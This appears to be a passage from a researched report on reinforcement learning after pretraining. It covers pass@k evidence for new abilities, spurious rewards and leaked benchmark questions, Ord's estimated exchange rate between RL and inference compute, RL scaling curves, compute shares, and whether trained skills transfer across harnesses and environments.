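Shen and colleagues used chess because they could measure the probability a model gives to every legal move. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, then trained them with RL on puzzles with one correct solution. Pass@1 rose in every RL run. Pass@16 rose for the smallest model tested with RL (20 million parameters) but stayed nearly flat or fell slightly for larger ones. Additional pretraining often raised pass@16 more than using the same amount of computation for RL.

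On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured. These two effects can cancel out in pass@16, as this invented example with 100 puzzles shows.

| Puzzles | Success rate before RL (%) | Success rate after RL (%) | Pass@16 before RL (%) | Pass@16 after RL (%) |
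|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy ones | 40 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 hard ones where a rare correct move gains | 1 | 15 | 15 | 93 |
| 20 hard ones where a wrong move gains | 10 | 0.5 | 81 | 8 |
| All 100 | 26 | 51 | 79 | 80 |

Pass@1 nearly doubles, mainly because of gains on the easy puzzles, where pass@16 was already at its ceiling. Among the hard puzzles, the model becomes able to solve about as many as it loses the ability to solve. Pass@16 can therefore stay flat even when the model learns to solve some new problems, so finding new abilities requires examining problems individually.

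The chess result is weaker evidence for new abilities than it may seem, because the starting model could already find some of these moves in repeated attempts. A move with a probability of just under 5% would turn up at least once in 16 attempts about 56% of the time. Raising such a move into the top three does make the model much better at the puzzle.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether RL only sharpens the fine-tuned model's move probabilities. They raised those probabilities to a fixed power and checked if the result matched the RL-trained model's. RL did sharpen the probabilities on average, but the best-fitting power varied widely between positions, and a single power described the change only moderately well. The models learned to consider a wider range of moves without looking further ahead, and still had trouble with continuations longer than five moves.

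After four passes over the RL data, the pass@16 of Qi and colleagues' small language models fell sharply, while the share of correct answers among the problems the models could solve kept rising.

### Predicting the result from pretraining loss

The chess models also allowed Shen and colleagues to measure how much the result of RL depends on pretraining. They summarise it as

score after RL = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

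L is the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts moves in human games it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the computation used for RL. C_ref is a reference amount of computation, 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The function f gives the expected pass@1 at C_ref, and g gives the points gained from each tenfold increase in RL computation. If f(L) were 50% and g were 8 points, the model would score 42% with 10¹⁹ operations of RL and 50% with 10²⁰.

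Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and the rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 in magnitude as RL went from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ operations. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues use the fitted formula to estimate that the best share of total computation to devote to RL rises from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. The formula applies only while scores are well below their ceiling, and it would need checking on larger models.

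To see whether the pattern holds outside chess, they pretrained a one-billion-parameter language model mainly on mathematical text and saved 14 versions at points from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. They then gave each version the same SFT and RL on mathematics problems. Again, lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and versions with more pretraining improved faster. All 14 came from a single run, in which loss falls as the number of tokens grows, so this check can't separate the effect of loss from that of token count.

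These results support the view that pretraining largely determines how much RL can improve a model. They don't show that RL only brings out abilities the base model already has, because the formula predicts pass@1 and a better-pretrained model could also be better at discovering new solutions.

### Random rewards and leaked test questions

A score can rise during RL for reasons largely unrelated to learning from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several useless or misleading rewards. One gave every answer a 50% chance of a reward, whatever it said. Another rewarded only answers that matched a known wrong one. The table gives the gains in percentage points. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

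| What earned the reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Chance | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| An answer in the required box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Random rewards raised MATH-500 scores almost three quarters as much as correct rewards did. They almost never improved models outside the Qwen family, and two OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage even for Qwen, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

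Shao and colleagues traced some of the gain to the Qwen model's use of code. Before RL, the model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with any of the misleading rewards raised the share containing code to around 90% or more. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, a share of 90% would have raised the score to 57.6%, a gain of about 8 points. The switch to code can therefore account for less than half of the 21.4-point gain.

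A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping in GRPO. Without clipping, the rewards' upward and downward pushes on a token's probability should cancel out. With the usual limits of 20%, clipping removes the incentive to push a probability of 0.9 below 0.72 in one round, but it never stops that probability from rising. The model therefore does more of what it already tended to do.

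Leaked test questions may also explain the gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. On a benchmark without leaked questions, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains to memorised questions. On LiveMathBench, a test without the same signs of leakage, the model improved only slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that it changed how it formatted its answers.

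The score before RL can also understate the base model's ability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower with its official chat format, so RL may partly be making up for the test's format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list *Spurious Rewards* among papers that may have understated the score before RL. They argue that RL should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

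Researchers still disagree about how much each of these factors contributes. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), some have found that random rewards don't reliably help and can make a model worse. *Checking the Checkers* cites evidence that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using random rewards to measure how much a model can improve without being told which answers are right.

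These findings weaken the evidence on both sides of the question of new abilities. A Qwen model's gain on MATH-500 is weak evidence that RL taught it anything. But leaked questions also inflate the number of problems a base model appears to solve when given many attempts, which makes RL look less useful in pass@k comparisons. The experiments with invented functions, puzzle languages and letter rules avoid both problems, and they show RL going beyond the starting model most clearly.

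### Testing agents

Chess puzzles involve several moves with replies from an opponent, but the other experiments here use problems that a model answers in one response. Testing a base model with many attempts is much harder on agentic tasks. At Mechanize's estimate of $7.50 per attempt, 1,024 attempts at one task would cost $7,680, and a set of 100 tasks would cost $768,000. Agentic results such as those for *Envs-FORGE* are usually pass@1 scores, which don't show whether a model gained a new ability or became more reliable at something it could already do.

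A base model may also fail an agentic task for a trivial reason, such as never writing a tool call that the harness accepts. It could then fail 1,024 times even if it has most of the knowledge the task needs. A fair comparison would first give the base model a short round of SFT on tool use, as NVIDIA did when it compared versions of Nemotron with and without mid-training.

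## How returns to reinforcement learning compare with returns to longer reasoning

A developer can raise a model's score by training it longer with RL or by letting it reason longer when people use it. Only the cost of reasoning recurs with every answer, so if RL could replace long reasoning at an affordable cost, the high running costs of reasoning models would be temporary. Ord's breakdown of Claude Sonnet 3.7's gain covered only a small initial amount of RL and did not show how much further RL would add.

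### An exchange rate from the o1 charts

Ord estimated how much RL it takes to replace a given amount of reasoning, using two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots o1's accuracy on AIME against RL compute, and the other plots it against compute per answer. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and span a factor of about 100. Over that range, more compute per answer raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to about 66%.

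Increasing inference 100-fold added 60 points, or 30 per tenfold increase, while increasing RL 100-fold added 33 points, or 16.5 per tenfold increase. Gaining 60 points with RL therefore takes 60/16.5 ≈ 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times as much RL. Ord rounds the RL slope to half the inference slope, which gives four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much RL. The estimates differ only because of how one reads the same chart. With Ord's rounded slope, multiplying inference by some factor has the same effect as multiplying RL by the square of that factor, so tripling the length of the reasoning matches using about ten times as much RL.

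Ord also checked a chart from the launch of o3, in which accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL, three for o1 and one more for o3. The gain is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the first estimate. He then checked OpenAI's comparison of the two models at different reasoning lengths. o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, as the rule predicts.

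o3 in turn needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. This would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but Ord infers that figure from the rule, so the comparison can't test it. If Kourabi and Patel are right that OpenAI built all these models on GPT-4o, the comparisons at least hold the base model fixed. They still mix the effect of more RL with any improvement in methods and tasks.

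The training charts may also overstate the returns to RL. OpenAI didn't publish the length of o1's answers at each point. If the answers grew longer during RL, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, some of the rise from 33% to 66% came from longer reasoning, and RL at a fixed length added less than 16.5 points per tenfold increase in training compute.

### When the one-off cost is worth paying

More RL can be cheaper than longer reasoning even though, by Ord's rule, it takes ten times as much RL to match the gain from tripling the reasoning length. Suppose a developer has spent R on RL and expects to spend I on running the model over its lifetime. Ten times as much RL would cost another 9R, while tripling the reasoning length would cost another 2I, so more RL is cheaper whenever I is above 4.5R.

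This condition was easy to meet for the first reasoning models. If RL cost 1% as much as pretraining, the model's lifetime running costs had to exceed only 4.5% of the pretraining cost. Ord notes that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them. But once RL costs as much as pretraining, running costs have to exceed 4.5 times the pretraining cost, and after another tenfold increase in RL, 45 times.

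Ord makes a similar argument about total training compute. If RL went from 1% of pretraining compute for o1 to 10% for o3, the total rose by only about a tenth. But a chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 suggested that RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute for that model. With pretraining held at 1 unit, using ten times as much RL then raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much, and each later tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by nearly ten.

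In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord expected that scaling up RL tenfold would bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In the revised version a month later, he allowed for "another jump or two" from scaling it up 10 or 100 times.

Ord also estimates that matching the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times as much RL. Each step took about 100 times as much pretraining compute, which two earlier analyses, one based on board games, equate to 1,000 times as much inference. Ord squares that 1,000 to get the RL figure. This is the least certain of Ord's estimates, because any error in the conversion from pretraining to inference is squared too.

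The exchange rate also exists only where both methods still raise the score. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that extra inference often looks more efficient for tasks a model can already solve with more inference. But it adds that RL lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference, including many of METR's. Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles are a small example. Epoch AI also accepts that the tasks RL makes possible often need many steps, so the developer pays for both the RL and the long outputs.

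### Why reinforcement learning might learn slowly

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord suggests why returns to reinforcement learning might be poor. During pretraining, the model receives the correct token after every prediction. Specifying one token out of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most text is fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

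In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most one bit of information from a whole attempt, and it gets the full bit only if it succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10%, the result carries 0.47 bits on average. That is less than 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and less than a millionth of a bit per token for an agentic attempt of a million tokens.

Ord cautions that these are limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. He adds that a reward for partial success can carry more than one bit, and that information about whether an attempt worked is usually more valuable than the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web page.

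The argument has a more basic gap. Suppose the score rises with compute as a + b log₁₀ C, and RL makes use of only one part in k of its compute. The score is then

a + b log₁₀(C/k) = (a − b log₁₀ k) + b log₁₀ C.

A constant inefficiency in RL would lower the whole curve by a fixed amount but leave its slope at b, so it can't explain a slope half as steep.

The poor return to reinforcement learning (RL) could arise because each training step uses more compute as training goes on. Suppose the model's answers lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in steps, it rises half as much with each tenfold increase in compute as it would if answer length stayed constant. Nobody outside OpenAI can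 check whether this happened with o1. If it did, part of the poor return came from letting answers grow, which developers can control. Microsoft AI, for instance, kept a low length limit early in RL.

Developers can also give the model more than one bit of information per attempt. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, did this for attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, that one mistake among hundreds of calls barely changes the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records the model's token probabilities with the hint. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. This is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with the hint in its prompt. Cursor doesn't report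 how much the method added to the scores.

### Epoch AI's objections to the estimate

In a reply published in February 2026, Epoch AI objected that Ord read slopes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers. Ord's revised version partly addresses this by including a later copy of the o1 chart with relative compute figures, which confirm the span of 100. There are still few points, and all the training curves come from one company and use versions of one mathematics test.

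The stronger objection is that RL methods have probably improved. Epoch AI points to a comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which their own training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If the slope in the o1 chart doubled from 16.5 to 33 points per tenfold increase in RL, a 60-point gain would take about 66 times as much RL instead of about 4,300 times. Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than OpenAI, so their improvement may not hold at OpenAI's scale. But the example shows how sensitive the 10,000 figure is to the slope, which is in the exponent.

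Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of training costs. Since then, developers have built better and more varied tasks, and have focused much of their effort on new fields instead of maximizing performance in mathematics and code. Both would make the o1 and o3 curves a poor guide to later models, although Epoch AI has no later curve from a leading company to replace them.

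### The falling cost of a fixed score

Epoch AI also argues that the price of any given level of ability falls fast, even if each new level is expensive at first. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath at high reasoning effort. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about 3. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold in a year (3^1.5 ≈ 5.2), at the low end of Epoch AI's very rough overall estimate of 5 to 10 times a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

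Developers lower the price by distilling large models into smaller ones, writing software that produces tokens more cheaply, and using better chips. They also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Distillation and briefer reasoning both replace inference compute with training compute, and Ord doubts that RL can do this with little training compute.

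More RL alone probably didn't produce the FrontierMath saving. Under Ord's rule, using 8.6 times fewer tokens would take about 74 times as much RL (8.6²), and the saving came within eight months. Better pretraining, better data or more efficient RL seems likelier to explain much of it, and the higher price per token suggests that GPT-5.2 may also be a larger model.

Epoch AI expects the fall in price to slow at some point, because very small models may never make good general agents. It also warns that distilled models tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than in other work, so prices may be falling more slowly than measured. A user who is content with last year's ability pays less each year, but a user who always wants the newest ability pays the high starting price each time, and will pay less only if starting prices also fall. The FrontierMath example doesn't show whether they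 do.

### A training curve with a ceiling

Ord's straight lines cover only the middle of a longer curve. Khatri and colleagues measured more of that curve in experiments that took over 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They found that the pass rate R during RL follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

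- R₀ is the pass rate before RL.
- A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steep the climb is around that point.

At C_mid, the curve's slope is about 0.58 × B × (A − R₀) per tenfold increase in compute. If the total gain, A − R₀, is 35 points, the slope is about 20 points when B is 1 and about 40 when B is 2. A developer with a better method can therefore improve scores twice as fast at C_mid and still level off at the same score.

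Differences in the ceiling show up only with a lot of compute. The table applies the formula to two invented recipes that both start at 30% and have B = 1. Recipe 1 has a ceiling of 55% and reaches its midpoint at 2,000 GPU-hours, while Recipe 2 has a ceiling of 65% but reaches its midpoint at 6,000.

| GPU-hours | Recipe 1 (%) | Recipe 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| 8,000 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
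| 32,000 | 53.5 | 59.5 |
| 128,000 | 54.6 | 63.4 |

A developer who compared the recipes at 2,000 GPU-hours would pick the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals among real methods, and they propose fitting the curve to the early part of each run to find the better method before completing the runs.

Their main test used an eight-billion-parameter model and about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and measured the pass rate on them every 100 steps, with 16 attempts per problem. They fitted the formula to results from roughly 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the earlier ones because scores at first rise too quickly to fit the curve. The fitted curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run followed it closely up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, results up to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted those up to 45,000. Three repeats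 of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 1.5 points of one another.

These predictions are much better tested than Ord's rule, but they cover only a two- or threefold increase in compute, which is a far shorter range. The ceiling is also specific to one model trained with many passes over one fixed set of problems. A developer who keeps adding new problems might exceed it.

Some training choices, such as how the algorithm scales rewards or averages over tokens, mainly changed how fast performance improved. Others raised the ceiling on performance. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised that ceiling from 52% to 61%. But undoing any single choice in the finished recipe hardly changed the ceiling and mostly slowed training, so the two kinds of choice aren't sharply distinct.

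Answer length matters most for the comparison with inference. When Khatri and colleagues raised the output limit from 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model learned more slowly at first but ended with a higher score and a higher fitted ceiling. On the fitted curves, no amount of further RL at 14,000 tokens would match the results at 32,000. Training compute can therefore replace inference compute only up to a point, after which the model needs more tokens to reason with. Model size also raised the ceiling. Scout, the larger model, beat the smaller model's performance with a sixth of its RL compute, so developers can get some of the gains they might seek from more RL by starting with a better model.

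### A power law without a ceiling

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a different curve. (Zelin Tan, who led this work, is not the Tan whose Meta team used a finished model to guide pretraining.) They trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with GRPO on mathematics problems and tracked the error rate L, the share of test problems the model gets wrong:

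log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N).

N is the number of parameters and E(N) sets the starting level. The exponent k(N), which measures how quickly a model of that size learns, rises with size but levels off towards K_max. N₀ is the size at which k reaches half of K_max. If k were 0.1, ten times as much compute would multiply the error rate by 10^−0.1, or 0.79. An error rate of 60% would fall to 48% after one tenfold increase and to 38% after two. Halving the error rate would take about 1,000 times as much compute.

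Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to models with up to 32 billion parameters, and it closely predicted how fast the 72-billion model would learn. The same form also fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The benefit of size levelled off enough that, when compute was limited, the 32-billion model did better than the 72-billion one because it could take more training steps. With the total amount of training fixed, each problem could be reused up to 25 times without significantly hurting performance, but at 100 times the model overfitted.

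In this formula the error rate approaches zero, so the implied ceiling is 100%. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the results from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours of their long run, it predicted that same ceiling, but the real curve flattened near 65%. Leaving out everything before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the prediction to 74%, while the sigmoid gave 64.5% for both ranges.

The two findings can both be right. Tan and colleagues say their fit covers a stage of rapid improvement, and a sigmoid and a power law are hard to tell apart in the early and middle part of a run. The power law may therefore predict the next stretch of training well but be a poor guide to the level performance finally reaches. Shen and colleagues, whose chess runs mostly stopped before levelling off, warn that nobody can reliably identify a sigmoid's ceiling without a run long enough to approach it.

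The choice of measure can also determine whether a scaling law appears. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained small game-playing networks, not language models. Average game scores predicted larger runs poorly, because reward size doesn't track learning smoothly. When the team instead ranked the networks by which did better on the same game levels, the ranking score rose steadily with the logarithm of compute and let them predict results with up to 100 times as much compute. However, in one of the two games the best network size didn't always grow with compute, and the team doubts that every environment has a scaling law.

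### How much of training is now reinforcement learning

The case for more RL depends on how much compute it uses relative to pretraining. DeepSeek is one of the few developers that publish these figures. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for all of post-training. Khatri and colleagues put the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model, at 100,000 GPU-hours. *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a set of notes on the company's report, puts DeepSeek-V3.2's post-training budget at more than 10% of its pretraining budget.

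Cursor has disclosed the highest shares of compute spent on training after the base model's pretraining. According to *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Cursor scaled RL 20 times further on Composer 1's base model and spent more compute on post-training than was used to pretrain that model. Composer 2.5 builds on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, and Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of its total compute to Cursor's own additional training and RL.

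| Model | Compute relative to pretraining | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | All post-training | Disclosed GPU-hours |
| o1 | about 1% | RL | Ord's guess |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | RL | Disclosed GPU-hours |
| o3 | about 10% | RL | Ord's illustration |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | RL | Ord's reading of an xAI chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | over 10% | All post-training | Disclosed, through reading notes |
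| Composer 1.5 | over 100% | All post-training | Disclosed |
| Composer 2.5 | about 570% | Continued pretraining and RL | From the disclosed 85% |

The last figure compares Cursor's share with everything Moonshot spent on Kimi K2 and K2.5. Cursor's share includes further next-token training as well as RL, so RL's part of it is unknown. Cursor also started from a finished model that someone else had paid for. A company that pretrains its own large model has to compare its RL spending with a much larger total.

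Measuring compute in GPU-hours also makes RL look larger than counting arithmetic operations would, because chips do less arithmetic per hour when they generate attempts than when they pretrain. Even so, the disclosed figures rose from well under 1% to over 100% in little more than a year. This increase matches the direction found in the chess experiments, where the best share for RL in Shen and colleagues' 20-million-parameter model rose from 5% to 32% as total compute increased.

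Cursor's results suggest that large amounts of RL still improved its models. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 start from the same Kimi checkpoint, but Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks and also changed its methods. Scores rose from 61.7% to 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 73.7% to 79.8% on SWE-Bench Multilingual. Cursor doesn't report how many tokens the models used to get these scores, so some of the gain may have come from longer answers.

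### Most research compute goes elsewhere

A final training run is only a small part of what a company spends on developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share for three companies, using Epoch AI's earlier estimates for OpenAI and the documents MiniMax and Z.ai published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

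| Company | Research compute spending | Share on final training runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their total spending, but all three shares are estimates with wide margins of error. About 40% of MiniMax's figure comes from one video model whose training cost Denain and Wu had to guess. Without the company's video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

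The rest of the money goes to experiments, unreleased models and generating synthetic data. When a company has a model write millions of reasoning traces to train its successor, it uses a lot of inference compute that appears in neither the pretraining nor the RL figure. The shares in the earlier table therefore understate the cost of the gains from post-training.

They also make Ord's cost barrier look less abrupt. Suppose a company spends 100 units on research compute, including 10 on final runs split equally between pretraining and RL. Ten times as much RL would multiply the cost of the final runs by 5.5 but raise the research budget only from 100 to 145, provided the preparatory experiments didn't grow as well. The next tenfold increase in RL would take the budget to 595.

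## Do skills learned in training environments carry over to other work?

More spending on RL would be easier to justify if training in one set of environments also made a model better at other work. Supporters of the practice view expect this because habits such as checking results are useful almost everywhere. If a model mainly learns to score well in its training environments, developers will have to build new ones for each kind of work they want agents to do.

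Skills learned in training could carry over to four kinds of work: new tasks of a familiar kind, familiar tasks in a new harness, tasks in a different field, and work that no program can grade. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the evidence that RL generalises comes from new tasks in a familiar setting, which is probably the least demanding test of the four.

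### New tasks of the same kind

Agents usually get better at new tasks that resemble the ones they practised. For example, after Wu and colleagues trained a model on 100 synthetic command-line tasks, it did better on separate command-line tests.

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*. Their employer, the data company Surge AI, built a simulated support department for an online computer-parts shop, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 customers, orders, products and other records. They trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 tasks and held back another 150, chosen at random. The pass rate on those 150 rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, or about 17 more tasks. However, Surge AI built the test itself, and the held-back tasks use the same shop and tools as the training tasks, so some of the gain could come from learning details of this shop,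 such as where it keeps its warranty rules.

The model also improved on three tests that Surge AI did not write. It gained 4.5 points on a test of making several tool calls at once, 7.4 on the retail part of the customer service test τ²-bench, and 6.8 on Tool Decathlon, which has long tasks across 32 applications. These gains are better evidence of a general skill, although retail customer service is very close to what the model practised. Mehta and colleagues suggest that Corecraft's realism helped the skills carry over, but they did not train a comparison model in a less realistic environment.

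Skills learned through ordinary RL don't always carry over, even to new tools. *SEAL* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on 400 examples of multi-step tool use and tested them on tools that weren't in the training data. Ordinary RL raised the average scores by about one point. A method that changed the learning environment along with the agent produced gains 2.2 to 4.3 times as large. Each figure comes from a single run, so the one-point gain may be noise.

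### A different harness

The harness determines which tools a model sees, how earlier steps appear in its context, and when an attempt ends. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model trained in one harness may come to depend on the order in which that harness presents earlier steps, or on its prompts to stop and reflect. KAT-Coder's developers therefore use several harnesses during RL.

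Zou and colleagues tested how far this dependence goes. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on attempts recorded in the QwenPaw harness, the OpenClaw harness or both, then tested it in Hermes, a harness they had not used for training. The table gives pass rates on PawBench, a test of agents.

| Harness used for training data | QwenPaw (%) | OpenClaw (%) | Hermes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 24.5 | 15.5 |
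| QwenPaw | 29.1 | 27.3 | 22.7 |
| OpenClaw | 30.0 | 29.1 | 24.5 |
| Both | 31.8 | 31.8 | 24.5 |

Training on OpenClaw attempts raised PawBench scores by 9.0 points in Hermes and 10.0 in QwenPaw, but only 4.6 in OpenClaw. This suggests that the model did not mainly learn OpenClaw's conventions. However, the AgentScope project publishes both PawBench and the trained models, so this is not an independent test.

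Less of the gain carried over in *OpenForgeRL* (2026), which used SFT and RL to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in a harness called ZeroClaw. The model's score on ClawEval, another test of agents, rose from 32.5% to 46.0% in ZeroClaw. In two harnesses it had not been trained in, the score rose from 11.4% to 14.7% (OpenClaw) and from 12.2% to 16.8% (Codex). Measured in points, these gains were about a quarter and a third of the gain in ZeroClaw. Relative to the starting scores, the gains were closer, at 42% in ZeroClaw, 29% in OpenClaw and 38% in Codex.

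The most careful experiment found that almost nothing carried over. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and then trained it with RL on recorded attempts at 183 software tasks in four harnesses. They kept a fifth harness, a very simple one, out of training. They evaluated on SWE-bench Verified, using the same hidden tests in every harness. They also compared two versions of GRPO, one that compares attempts only within a harness and one that pools attempts from all four.

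In the four training harnesses, RL added 0.5 points with separate comparisons and 0.8 with pooling. In the fifth harness, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The choice of harness had a much larger effect than RL, with solve rates of 2.1% in Aider and 9.3% in OpenHands, averaged over all versions of the model. RL barely changed how often the model searched, edited or ran tests, but switching harnesses changed this a great deal.

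This is compatible with Zou and colleagues' result. RL hardly improved Le and colleagues' model even in the harnesses it had practised in, so there was little gain to transfer. The model was weak, and for most of the experiment it learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts instead of making new ones as it improved. Le and colleagues also measured the gain from RL after SFT, while Zou and colleagues measured the whole gain over an untrained starting model. Much of what carries over may come from SFT. *DCAS* (2026) found that SFT on attempts with explicit plans helped in harnesses the model had never seen, although its experiments only partly support planning as the reason.

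Developers can also adapt the harness to the model. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) did this during RL. One teacher model improved the tools, and another wrote advice on how to approach particular repairs. A nine-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 9.8 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than with ordinary GRPO. The benefit of the advice lasted after the team removed it for testing, so the model had learned something from it. But the improved tools stayed in place, so part of the score is due to the harness.

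A model that succeeds about as often in a new harness may still cost much more to run. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but tokens used per solved task varied 40-fold.

### Another field

Microsoft AI mixed single-answer problems from science, mathematics and competitive programming into the training of its coding and tool-use specialist model. It found that these problems made RL more stable and improved the model's software engineering and tool use, while the agentic tasks neither helped nor hurt its performance on single-answer science and mathematics. The company gives no scores, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The agentic tasks may not have helped in return because a mathematics problem seldom requires searching files or recovering from a failed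 command, whereas an agent has to reason at every step.

Liu and colleagues ran a harsher test by training on one of four text-based environments at a time. In WebShop the agent looks for a product that fits a request, in Sokoban it pushes a box through a grid, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in SciWorld it runs laboratory experiments. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they had fine-tuned on attempts from every environment except Sokoban. They repeated each 150-step RL run three times. The averages below are calculated from their success rates.

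| Environment used for RL | Gain there (points) | Other three, before RL (%) | Other three, after RL (%) | Other three, after RL with distractions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 60.6 | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| WebShop | 28.7 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |
| SciWorld | 20.2 | 24.8 | 22.5 | not run |

The model improved a lot in the environments it practised in, but all 12 of its scores in other environments fell. For the last column, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to the text the agent saw in about half of its attempts, such as a remark that a wall was blue. This nearly eliminated the drop from training on WebShop and helped a little in the other two cases, perhaps because the agent could rely less on the exact wording of one environment.

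The earlier fine-tuning protected the skills it covered. Training on Sokoban cut the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0% in a version of the model without that fine-tuning, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuning data did not include Sokoban, however, and training on WebShop cut the fine-tuned model's Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other version's Sokoban score hardly changed.

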